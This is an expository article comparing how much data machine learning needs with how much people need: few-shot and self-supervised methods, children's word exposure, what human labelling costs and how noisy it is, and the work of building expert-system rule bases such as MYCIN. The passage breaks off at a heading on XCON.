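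|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | not applicable |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The error rate for people is an upper limit, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. The program matched them, and it lost hardly any accuracy when its background data was cut to a sixth of the original amount. The same cut roughly doubled the networks' errors.

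Bayesian Program Learning could learn a new character from one example only after training on hundreds of others. It also had recordings of people drawing those characters, while the networks had only the finished images, so some of its advantage came from richer data. A network can also make up for what it lacks with more examples. When Lake and colleagues rotated the training characters to create four times as many, the prototypical network's error fell from 13.7% to 6.0%. Another network, which also trained on stretched and distorted copies, reached 1.5%, well below the figure for people. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets, and that a fair test should limit machines to the same. Under those stricter conditions, their program held the record for years, and *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still described it as the best method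 that did without such extra training images.

The drawing program works because people really did make these characters with strokes. It has nothing to offer for a photograph of a dog.

### Questions answered by a written program

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) combined neural networks with hand-written logic. The researchers tested the system on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as "How many red objects are there?". One network finds the objects and describes each as a list of numbers. Another translates the question into a short program, in this case "keep the red objects, then count them". A hand-written executor then runs the program on the objects to produce an answer.

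The system learns which objects are red from the final answers, without labels for individual objects. The executor uses the probability that each object is red instead of a yes-or-no decision, so gradient descent can trace a wrong count back to the objects responsible and adjust how the network identifies red objects. The system doesn't have to learn how to count, because people have already programmed that part.

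When trained on 10% of the images, the system answered 98.9% of questions correctly, while the best competing network managed 68.4%. When trained on all the images, both scored around 99%. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a later review, puts the lead over other methods at 14 points, so its size depends on which systems one compares. People had supplied much more than the questions and answers. They had designed the language of the programs, written the executor, and trained the object finder on 4,000 other CLEVR pictures with a box around every object. A computer could draw those boxes for free because it had generated the pictures, but annotators would have to draw them on real photographs.

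The advantage also disappeared on real photographs, where Mao and colleagues found that their system performed only about as well as ordinary networks. They had designed it around objects, their properties and the relations between them, but questions about photographs often concern events or activities. Extending the system would mean working out how to represent these too, and the later section on rule bases looks at how much effort that kind of work takes.

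### Learning from images without labels

Pretraining gets its prior knowledge from data, so nobody has to write it down. For text, the usual method is to predict the next word. Images have no next word, but a program can hide part of an image and train a network to predict what's missing. This is self-supervised learning, in which the data itself supplies the answers. One version, I-JEPA, works as follows:

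1. The program cuts a photograph into 196 patches and hides four blocks of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
3. A second encoder computes vectors for the hidden blocks. Its weights are a slowly changing average of the first encoder's weights.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, takes the vectors of the visible patches and the positions of the hidden blocks, and tries to guess the vectors from step 3.
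5. The error is the squared distance between the guess and the true vectors. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The network predicts vectors rather than pixels, so it doesn't have to get every blade of grass right. If a dog's head is visible and its body is hidden, the encoder does better when its vectors capture that the picture contains a dog. Gradient descent doesn't update the second encoder, because if it adjusted both, they could reach a perfect score by producing the same vector for every picture. After pretraining, developers discard the predictor and use the encoder as the starting point for their own labelled task.

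In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) added a random element to I-JEPA so it can represent several plausible contents for a hidden block. They pretrained on ImageNet without its labels, then fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, or 12 to 13 photographs for each of the 1,000 categories. Their larger network got 70.8% right. Other methods that learn by predicting hidden parts scored between 67% and 73% in the same test. With 25 photographs per category, the networks Hestness and colleagues trained from scratch were still barely better than guessing.

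*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) had already reported a higher accuracy, 76.6% with 1% of the labels, using a bigger pretrained network and an extra step in which the model labelled the remaining images itself. A standard convolutional network trained on all the labels scored the same. Larger pretrained networks also lose less accuracy when labels are removed. In *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale* (2022), cutting the labels from 100% to 1% lowered accuracy by 26.3 points for the smallest network and 15.4 points for the largest.

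Most projects today download a pretrained model instead of pretraining their own. One such model, *DINOv3* (2025), learned from web images without labels and classifies images about as well as models trained with labels or captions. In *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, with its weights unchanged, on underwater photographs in 20 categories, such as sharks, starfish and divers. The model turned each photograph into 768 numbers. Logistic regression, the same simple method used to sort complaints by word counts, then used those numbers to assign the photograph to a category.

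They scored the results by F-measure, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. They averaged it over the categories, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

| Training labels | Average F-measure |
|---|---|
| 13 per category (260 in all) | 81.8% |
| Up to 144 per category | 88.5% |
| All 6,559 | 91.5% |
| All 6,559, earlier network fine-tuned for the task | 88.9% |

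With 260 labels, logistic regression came within about seven points of a network trained on 25 times as many. That network had also been pretrained, on ImageNet, so the comparison shows the benefit of a better pretrained model, not the whole benefit of pretraining. Rost and colleagues also chose one setting of the logistic regression by testing values on the full labelled training set, so the result depended on more than the 260 labels.

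*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) measured how many labels a small pretrained model needs to match a general language model used without fine-tuning. The average across eight tasks was about 100. Results from such small samples vary a lot with the choice of examples, and allowing for this raised the number by 100% to 200%. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the number is probably higher now.

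### Images unlike the pretraining data

Pretraining gives a model knowledge of the kind of data it was trained on. DINOv3 had no special training on underwater photographs, but they are still photographs, and web images include plenty of fish. Radar images are a harder case. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) compares several versions of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on a radar classification task. One version's pretraining included unlabelled images from the same source as the test images. With 100 or fewer labelled images per category, that version beat the next best by well over 20 points.

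A radar version pretrained without images from that source did much less well. It beat the ordinary public model by 7.3 points with 10 labels per category, but was slightly behind it with 100 or more. Pretraining on the right general type of image helped less than pretraining on a large stock of unlabelled images from the task itself, which not every project has.

Unlabelled images may matter less on other tasks. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) chose tasks on which pretrained image models do badly if their weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning a small number of the models' weights on a few labels often worked as well as methods that also used the task's unlabelled images. Those methods used unlabelled images after pretraining, though, while the radar model learned from its unlabelled images during pretraining.

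### Marcus's critique

The best-known complaint about how much data deep learning needs came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, before most of these models existed. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with the method and put "data hungry" first. He illustrated the point with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, without seeing thousands of labelled examples. Marcus argued that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

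Marcus also cited an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules from a few unlabelled examples in two minutes. His other argument concerned convolution, which handles an object that moves across the picture, but not one seen from a new angle. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues had warned that handling changes like this might take exponentially more labelled examples or exponentially more feature detectors. Marcus concluded that deep learning should be kept but needed other techniques alongside it, including symbolic ones.

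Replies to Marcus's article came within days. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called it disappointing. In tweets that Synced (2018) and TNW reported, he complained that it barely addressed deep learning's achievements, in translation for example, and gave too little weight to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. He also pointed out that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to answers. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed and suggested that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning.

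LeCun's distinction has turned out to matter most. A network can learn its representations from unlabelled data, and a new task may then take 13 labels per category. The argument that deep learning cannot learn from definitions has fared worst. Given only a written instruction, GPT-3.5 sorted complaint tweets about as well as a fine-tuned network, and today's chat models easily handle the invented word "schmister" once it is defined. Deep learning is also no longer necessarily a poor choice when a project has few labels of its own.

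Models still need large amounts of data, but pretraining shifted the need from labelled examples to unlabelled ones, and the amounts grew enormously. Marcus also wrote that neural networks generalize well only if the test data resembles the training data. The radar results suggest that this still holds to some extent, although "training data" now means a large part of the web.

### What counts as a child's data

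Marcus's comparison of machines with people depends on whether one counts prior experience. The infants in the experiment learned a rule in two minutes, but they had already been listening to people for seven months.

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. For older children, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words by adolescence, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives 100 million to a billion by the age of 13. Language models train on 1 to 10 trillion words, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). Even the highest estimate for a child is only a thousandth of the lowest for a model.

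Comparing children and language models by word count leaves out a lot about both. Children see and touch the things people talk about, and adults answer them. They are also born with brains that evolution has shaped for learning to speak, and word counts don't include this prior knowledge. A language model learns about law, chemistry and programming in dozens of languages, which no child does. For these reasons, *Reading Without a Reader* treats such comparisons as accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude.

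Experiments with animals can control the input much better. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey (2023) raised newborn chicks in chambers that contained a single object. A simulation then produced the images a chick would have seen while moving around, and vision transformers trained on those images without labels. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles, and they needed no more data than the chicks did on this simple task.

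Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best entries. The top score was 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for an individual adult. These scores are respectable for so little text, and ten times as much data added only five points.

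The models did much worse on constructions that rarely occur in speech to children. On a benchmark of these, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and models trained on up to 50 million words were barely better than chance at forming questions. Children master most of this by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

BabyLM's training conditions also differ from a child's. Many models train on the same text several times, up to 10 times under the current rules, so a model with a budget of 100 million words may process a billion. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think this needs more justification. The texts also vary. Speech addressed to children made up about 10% of one winning model's training data and none of another's. This seems to matter less than one might expect, since models trained on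 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

Frank offers a clue to the source of the remaining gap. Parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children fit a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of the child's age. The exponent would be 1 if every hour of listening counted the same, but the estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. With an exponent of 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, whereas an exponent of 1 would only double them. Older children can need far less exposure to learn a word. A preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo, even though a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. When Frank trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the models' exponents stayed close to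 1.

Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that they use the words and grammar they already know to work out what a new word means. That knowledge would reduce the number of examples they need, as an expert's hint or a pretrained encoder does for a model, except that children keep adding to it as they learn. Frank's evidence is statistical and doesn't show which cause matters most.

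### Labels for checking the result

These kinds of prior knowledge do little to reduce the number of labels needed for testing. Suppose the shop's sorter is right about 90% of the time, and the shop wants to know its accuracy to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for a sample proportion gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 860 labelled emails. The number is the same whether the sorter learned from a million labels, from 13 per category or from none.

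Rost and colleagues trained a usable classifier with 260 labels but tested it on 1,612, six times as many. Dolphins, octopuses, squid and sea cucumbers were rare, with only 10 test images each, so a single missed octopus lowers the share of octopuses found by 10 points. If the shop wants a separate figure for each kind of complaint, accurate to within two points, it may need several hundred labelled emails of every kind, and it will have to read many others to find the rare ones.

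## What a hand-made label costs

At half a minute each, labelling the 860 emails in the shop's test set would take one person about seven hours. Labelling every pixel in 860 street photographs could take that person two years of full-time work. *MUSES* (2024), which describes a dataset for self-driving cars, reports 11,827 hours for 2,500 images, or nearly five hours per image.

### How people make a labelled dataset

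Someone first has to decide what the labels will be. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects in them. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the researchers took candidate categories from an earlier dataset and a list of common words, and asked children aged four to eight to name every object they saw. The researchers then voted on the 272 candidates and kept 91. The first release still had no outlines for 11 of these, including hats and shoes, which were too numerous, and windows and doors, which were too ambiguous.

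The next step is to write guidelines. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) defines a perfect box as the smallest one that contains all visible parts of an object. Annotators still needed to know whether a camera includes its strap and whether a fountain includes its water. In some parts of the world, they took "human hand" to mean the whole arm. The researchers drew two model boxes for each of 600 categories and showed them to annotators before every session.

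Annotators then need training, and many don't get through it. For Open Images, they had to draw 800 test boxes accurately, in no more than 20 seconds each. Only about one in three COCO workers passed the training task for outlining objects. Experts need training too. In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (2025), medical students practised on 50 X-rays first, and even senior radiologists had a training session with 20 images. *On the construction of a large-scale database* (2025) describes a lung-scan project that began with eight physicians in specialist training and lost five, because their labels were unsatisfactory or they didn't have time to continue.

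Most projects collect more than one opinion per example. Eight workers looked at each COCO photograph to find the categories in it. Open Images used seven votes when the annotators were crowdsourced, but only one to three when they were trained staff. For the liver scans in *TriALS* (2026), a second annotator reviewed every outline, and a radiologist with over ten years' experience settled disagreements. Projects can also buy labelling as a service. *MESSI* (2025), a set of city images taken from different heights, used subcontractors to label the images, with categories and a procedure defined by the researchers. Two independent checks followed, and images with mistakes went back to the annotator.

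The last step is an audit, in which someone relabels a sample. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports relabelling 30 of its 5,000 street scenes.

### Building ImageNet

For *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) wanted 500 to 1,000 good photographs for each of tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. They typed the nouns into image search engines, in several languages, and collected over 10,000 candidates per noun on average. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to sort through the candidates.

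The first plan for labelling ImageNet was to hire undergraduates. In their talk *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) explained that the team dropped this plan after calculating that the job would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working day and night. The calculation assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images per second. The team also considered letting algorithms do part of the work, but a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of the time. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped to produce a collection of 15 million images.

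Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate images and picked the ones that matched. The number of votes an image needed depended on the category. At least ten people voted on a sample of images from each category, which produced a table for converting votes into probabilities. If two people said yes and nobody said no, an image in the "cat" category had a 97% chance of being correct, but an image in the "Burmese cat" category had only an 83% chance. Workers then voted on each remaining image until its probability was high enough.

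ImageNet's makers never published what it cost, according to *FathomNet* (2022), but *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports the cost of repeating part of the work. In December 2021, Mechanical Turk workers went through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images again, using a replica of the original tool. They earned $1.50 for each task of 480 images, and the median task took 9 minutes, or 1.13 seconds per image. With Amazon's 20% fee, the total was $24,365, or 1.9 cents per training image.

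The original work must have required many more judgements than the repeat, because about three quarters of the images in the repeat were already known to be good, compared with one in ten candidates the first time. At 1.13 seconds per image, the undergraduates would have needed 43 years instead of 19, and the full plan would have cost about $4.5 million at the 2021 rates.

### A cost formula

The cost of a set of labels is roughly:

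cost = F + n × (t/60) × w × r / k

F is the fixed cost, n the number of examples, t the minutes per label, w the hourly wage, r the number of people who label each example, and k the share of the work that the project keeps. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) mentions the time researchers spend specifying the data, designing the interface and developing the procedure, all of which belongs in F.

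The table applies the formula to 10,000 photographs labelled by crowd workers and 10,000 lung scans labelled by physicians. The times were measured in the ImageNet repeat and the lung-scan project. The physicians' rate comes from *Task design for crowdsourced glioma cell annotation in microscopy images* (2024), which puts half an hour of a board-certified pathologist's time at about $120. Physicians still in training would probably cost less. The fixed cost, the number of repeats and the physicians' k are invented.

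| | Crowd workers, photographs | Physicians, lung scans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (F) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Examples (n) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes per label (t) | 0.019 | 3.5 |
| Hourly wage, with any fee (w) | $12 | $240 |
| People per example (r) | 5 | 2 |
| Share kept (k) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | $2,190 | $352,000 |

Preparation accounts for nearly all of the cost of the crowd's labels but less than 1% of the cost of the physicians'. This difference matters most when a project needs more labels. Buying ten times as many would halve the error on a learning curve with an exponent of −0.3, but it would raise the total cost to about $3,900 for the crowd and $3.5 million for the physicians.

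### Why some labels take hours

Detailed labels take much longer to make than rough ones. Cityscapes annotators needed over 90 minutes to label every pixel of a street scene, including checks, but were allowed less than 7 minutes for a version with rough outlines. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) calculates that drawing boxes around the cars and people in one of these scenes, and only listing things like road and sky, would take about 3 minutes. Checking can take almost as long as drawing. For a MUSES scene of medium difficulty, annotators spent 3 hours drawing and 2 hours 40 minutes on quality control.

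Better tools and training can bring these times down. In *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (2012), Su, Deng and Fei-Fei measured a median of 42 seconds per box, including checks. Six years later, Open Images annotators needed 7.4 seconds per box. They clicked on the object's top, bottom, left and right edges instead of the corners of an imaginary box, and their training meant that each box no longer needed checking. In *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled a street once in 3D to cover about 240 video frames, an average of 45 seconds per frame.

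Labelling text also takes time. Experienced annotators working on *GiesKaNe* (2025), a collection of historical texts, tagged about 1,000 words an hour from scratch and 2,000 when a program had tagged the text first. Marking the full grammatical structure of a sentence is slower. In the early 1990s, trained annotators of American English averaged about 750 words an hour, or two minutes for a 25-word sentence, even though they were only correcting a program's output.

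Outlining one type of region in a child's brain tumour took a median of 48 minutes in *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* (2025). In *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* (2025), two radiologists needed roughly 8 to 15 minutes per case for a different outlining task. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that medical-imaging studies rarely give the labelling time per image and almost never the total cost.

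| Label | Time | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a photograph shows a given category | 1.13 seconds | 2023 | *Neglected Free Lunch* |
| All COCO categories in a photograph | 36 seconds | 2023 | *Neglected Free Lunch* |
| Box around one object, with checks | 42 seconds | 2012 | Su and colleagues |
| Box around one object, trained staff | 7.4 seconds | 2018 | *The Open Images Dataset V4* |
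| Outline of one object | 79 seconds | 2014 | *Microsoft COCO* |
| 25-word sentence, every word tagged | 90 seconds | 2025 | *GiesKaNe* |
| Lung scan | 3.5 minutes | 2025 | *On the construction of a large-scale database* |
| One region of a brain tumour | 48 minutes | 2025 | *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* |
| Street scene, every pixel | 90 minutes | 2016 | *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* |
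| Street scene, every pixel, two rounds of drawing and checking | 3 hours to 8 hours 40 minutes | 2024 | *MUSES* |

The price of a label depends on who makes it as well as how long it takes, because experts charge much more per hour. Labelling brain-tumour cells in one microscopy image cost about $10 on Mechanical Turk and $120 with a pathologist. Crowd workers can do some work that seems to need an expert. In *Real-time near infrared artificial intelligence using scalable non-expert crowdsourcing in colorectal surgery* (2024), crowd workers outlined the bowel and abdominal wall in 27,000 frames of surgical video. Experts took two minutes per frame, so this saved an estimated 902 hours of expert time.

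Searching for rare cases also adds to the cost. If one lung scan in 100 shows a certain disease, finding 100 positive cases means reading about 10,000 scans. At the physicians' rate in the example, reading each scan once would cost $140,000, or $1,400 per positive case.

Privacy limits who can label the data. A hospital can't simply post its patients' scans on a public website. In *MarkIt* (2021), three radiologists labelled anonymised X-rays in a private project, and the X-ray study with medical students ran its labelling software inside the hospital's own network. Removing names and setting up secure access add to the fixed cost.

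### Paying for work that nobody uses

Rejected work can greatly increase the time a label takes. In Su and colleagues' study, drawing a box once, checking it once and searching once for missed objects took 88 seconds on average. But the checkers accepted only 62% of the boxes, and every rejected box had to be drawn and checked again, which raised the time per accepted box to about 132 seconds.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. The 41 crowd workers who said they had skills in English language cost $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann disregarded 23 of them but had to pay them all, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels, which was more than the crowd workers' initial cost but less than their cost per 100 usable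 labels.

Hartmann's selection was strict, however. It removed anyone who did worse than chance on comments that required extra context, and then the less accurate half of everyone left, however carefully they had worked. Since 20 of the 48 crowd workers and students survived both steps, only about eight can have failed the first. The selection kept just two of the seven students, but Hartmann didn't include the cost of the other five in the students' price, which would have raised it to about $240 per 100 usable labels. The study shows how much discarded work can add to the cost of usable labels, but it doesn't show that students are cheaper. Selecting people by accuracy also requires a gold standard, a set of labels that the project treats as correct, which someone has to make first.

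### What annotators earn

Hartmann paid the crowd workers £15 an hour, which is considered very high on Prolific, where they were recruited. The students received 30 Swiss francs for about an hour's work. The 2021 repeat of ImageNet paid about $10 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. The £15 and $10 rates were probably generous. *FathomNet* cites reviews that put average pay on Mechanical Turk at $3 to $3.50 an hour. It also estimates that COCO's first release took over 70,000 hours of work and cost about $295,000, or roughly $4.20 an hour. At $10 an hour, the same work would have cost over $700,000.

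Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so slower workers earn less per hour, and the person who posted the task can refuse to pay for work they reject. In the ImageNet repeat, the researchers rejected 7.8% of the completed tasks, for reasons such as picking out too few images, and paid only for the rest. The workers bore the loss, which is why k is 1 for the crowd in the cost example. Only people with an approval rate of at least 90% could take part, so a rejection can also keep a worker from getting later jobs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, counts the labelling of ImageNet as "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri coined for human labour that users of the finished technology rarely see.

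### Measuring agreement

Wrong or inconsistent labels are called label noise. Projects usually look for it by comparing two or more people's labels for the same examples. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Kappa, the scale used for the complaint tweets, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The three radiologists in *MarkIt* agreed on 90% of their labels, but their kappa was only 0.63. Most X-rays don't show any given disease, so people often agree even when they guess. Two people who each marked a random 16% of the X-rays as positive would agree 73% of the time, and putting 0.90 and 0.73 into the formula gives 0.63. Annotators agree more on clearer tasks. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient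 Negation Detection* (2026), annotators of 1,000 radiology reports reached a kappa of 0.957.

The Dice score, a common measure of agreement between two outlines, is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. Two radiologists outlining liver lesions for *TriALS* averaged 0.74 on scans made with a contrast agent and 0.57 on scans without one. Both had the right training, but the lesions were hard to see.

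### Errors in well-known test sets

People can also agree on a wrong label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for mistakes in ten widely used datasets. They had models predict the label of each test example without training on it, and flagged labels that looked doubtful given the predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample for the two largest datasets. The workers saw the original label and the model's suggestion, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three of them thought it applied.

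About half of the flagged labels were errors. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. The true rates may be higher, because the workers checked only the examples that the method flagged.

ImageNet's makers had found far fewer mistakes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports 5 errors in a sample of 1,500 images, or 0.3%. The sample came from a different part of the dataset, collected in the same way. Some of the gap comes from what counts as an error. In 597 of the 2,916 cases, both labels were right because the photograph showed both objects, and in another 598 the workers reached no majority. Without these cases, the error rate is still 3.4%, ten times the makers' figure. The way checkers were asked about the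 labels may explain much of the remaining gap. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and someone checking a photograph may accept the breed on the label until they are offered a second breed, with example pictures of both.

Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested on ImageNet. But larger networks were more likely to reproduce the original mistakes, and they did worse than smaller ones on the images whose labels had been corrected. If the share of mislabelled images rose by only 6%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company with a noisy test set could therefore choose the worse model without noticing.

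### How noise raises the number of labels

Suppose 60% of the shop's emails containing "still" are complaints, compared with 40% of the others. If annotators get a random 20% of the labels wrong, the shares in the labelled data become 56% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. That variation falls with the square root of the number of emails, so detecting the smaller gap as reliably takes (20/12)², or 2.8, times as many labels.

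If a share η of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is 1.6 for an error rate of 10%, 6.25 for 30% and 25 for 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information. The formula doesn't apply to systematic errors. If every annotator marks polite questions about late parcels as "other", the model will learn to do the same, however many labels the shop buys.

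### Several cheap labels or one careful one

When annotators make mistakes independently, a majority vote removes many of them. If each person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Five such people cost less than one expert with 94% accuracy if the expert charges more than five times as much as each of them. Voting helps much less when the task is hard for everyone. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right only 68% of the time.

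Annotators often share the same misunderstandings. In Hartmann's study, crowd workers who claimed English-language skills were right 68.5% of the time on average, and students 80.8%. Their combined majority vote was right 86.2% of the time, but with about ten votes per comment it should have been well over 90% if their errors were independent. The annotators' comments revealed one shared error: the guidelines counted "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people treated them as referring to nobody in particular. More votes would not have corrected this error, and Hartmann decided that the guidelines needed changing.

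Instead of requiring a majority vote, COCO counted a category as present if any of the eight workers reported it, and removed false alarms at a later stage. Under this rule, eight crowd workers together found more of the objects than any one of the seven researchers who did the same task. Su and colleagues found it cheaper to have one person draw a box and another check it than to have two people draw it, because checking took less than half as long as drawing.

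For training data, it can be better to label many examples once than to label fewer examples several times. Suppose the shop can afford 50,000 judgements from people who are right 80% of the time. By the noise formula, 50,000 emails with one label each are worth about 18,000 perfect labels, while 10,000 emails with five votes each are worth about 7,800. This assumes that the shop has plenty of unlabelled emails and that the mistakes are random. A hospital with only 500 scans of a rare disease has no others to label, so a second opinion may be the only way to get more out of them. Repeated labels are also worth paying for in a test set, where a wrong label counts against a model that gave the right answer.

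## What a hand-written rule base costs

A hospital with only 500 scans of a rare disease could ask its radiologists how they recognise the disease and turn their answers into rules. This requires no training labels, but it still takes a lot of the radiologists' expensive time. In his 1977 paper *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing knowledge-based systems. This problem is now called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

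*Knowledge Engineering* explains that the developers of the medical program MYCIN had already had trouble adding knowledge to DENDRAL, an earlier program for working out the structure of molecules. At first, the atomic weight of carbon was part of DENDRAL's code, so adding a new element meant editing the code. Moving such facts into a separate store made them trivial to add. Experts' judgement was much harder to collect. Usually a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert and wrote the rules, but the engineer started out knowing little about the field, and the words experts use with a novice are probably too imprecise for a program that has to perform well. *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that some tasks have no human experts to interview.

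### Adding one rule to MYCIN

MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, identified the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. Each rule gave its conclusion a certainty factor, with 1 meaning complete certainty. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reproduces a session with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts find and fill gaps in the rules:

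1. MYCIN attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, that should have been on the list.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed rule 184, the source of the *Pseudomonas* answer. This rule gave *Pseudomonas* weak support (0.3) if the bacterium had a certain shape, staining result and tolerance of oxygen, and if its broader category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but thought that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category.
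3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have supplied the category. One was for meningitis in babies up to two months old and the other for infections caught in hospital. The expert agreed that neither applied, so a rule was missing.
4. The expert typed a new rule with two conditions, one about the type of infection and one about where the sample came from. TEIRESIAS misread them as four, including a false requirement that the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the expert corrected the mistakes.
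5. TEIRESIAS compared the draft with existing rules. Most rules on the same topic that mentioned those two things also mentioned how the bacteria had entered the body, so it proposed a third condition, entry through the gut. The expert accepted.
6. TEIRESIAS ran the case again, and all three errors had gone. With the category known, rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule could now identify *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

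The expert also had to record a reason for the new rule. MYCIN's experts had sometimes come across an old rule that seemed to make no sense and wondered why anyone had added it.

Davis staged this session by deleting an existing rule and teaching it to the program again. TEIRESIAS addresses its user as "Dr. Davis", so he apparently played the expert too. A physician stating a rule for the first time would have found it harder. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS.

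Their usual procedure was slower. The expert told the engineer what to change, and the engineer edited the rules and reran old cases. They discussed any problems, and then the expert tried new cases until something else went wrong. MYCIN's developers saw the time this took as one of the key problems in building an expert system. The procedure also required cases with answers decided by an expert, so people had to supply labels for testing even though the program didn't learn from them.

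### Rules that affect each other

MYCIN's developers assumed that an expert could always write a new rule without looking at the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules, mostly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor without a comparison.

In MYCIN, for example, two rules supporting the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y gave it x + y(1 − x). Suppose the shop's email sorter works the same way, and one rule gives "complaint" 0.6 if the email mentions a late parcel. Someone later adds a rule that gives it 0.7 if the email mentions a late parcel and asks for a refund. An email that does both satisfies both rules, so "complaint" gets 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.88. To get the intended 0.7, the person adding the second rule would have had to know about the first.

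Whenever someone added or changed a rule, EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for other fields, checked for such overlaps and for rules with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. 750 rules form about 281,000 pairs, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million. Most pairs contain unrelated rules, but somebody still has to find the related ones.

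### XCON

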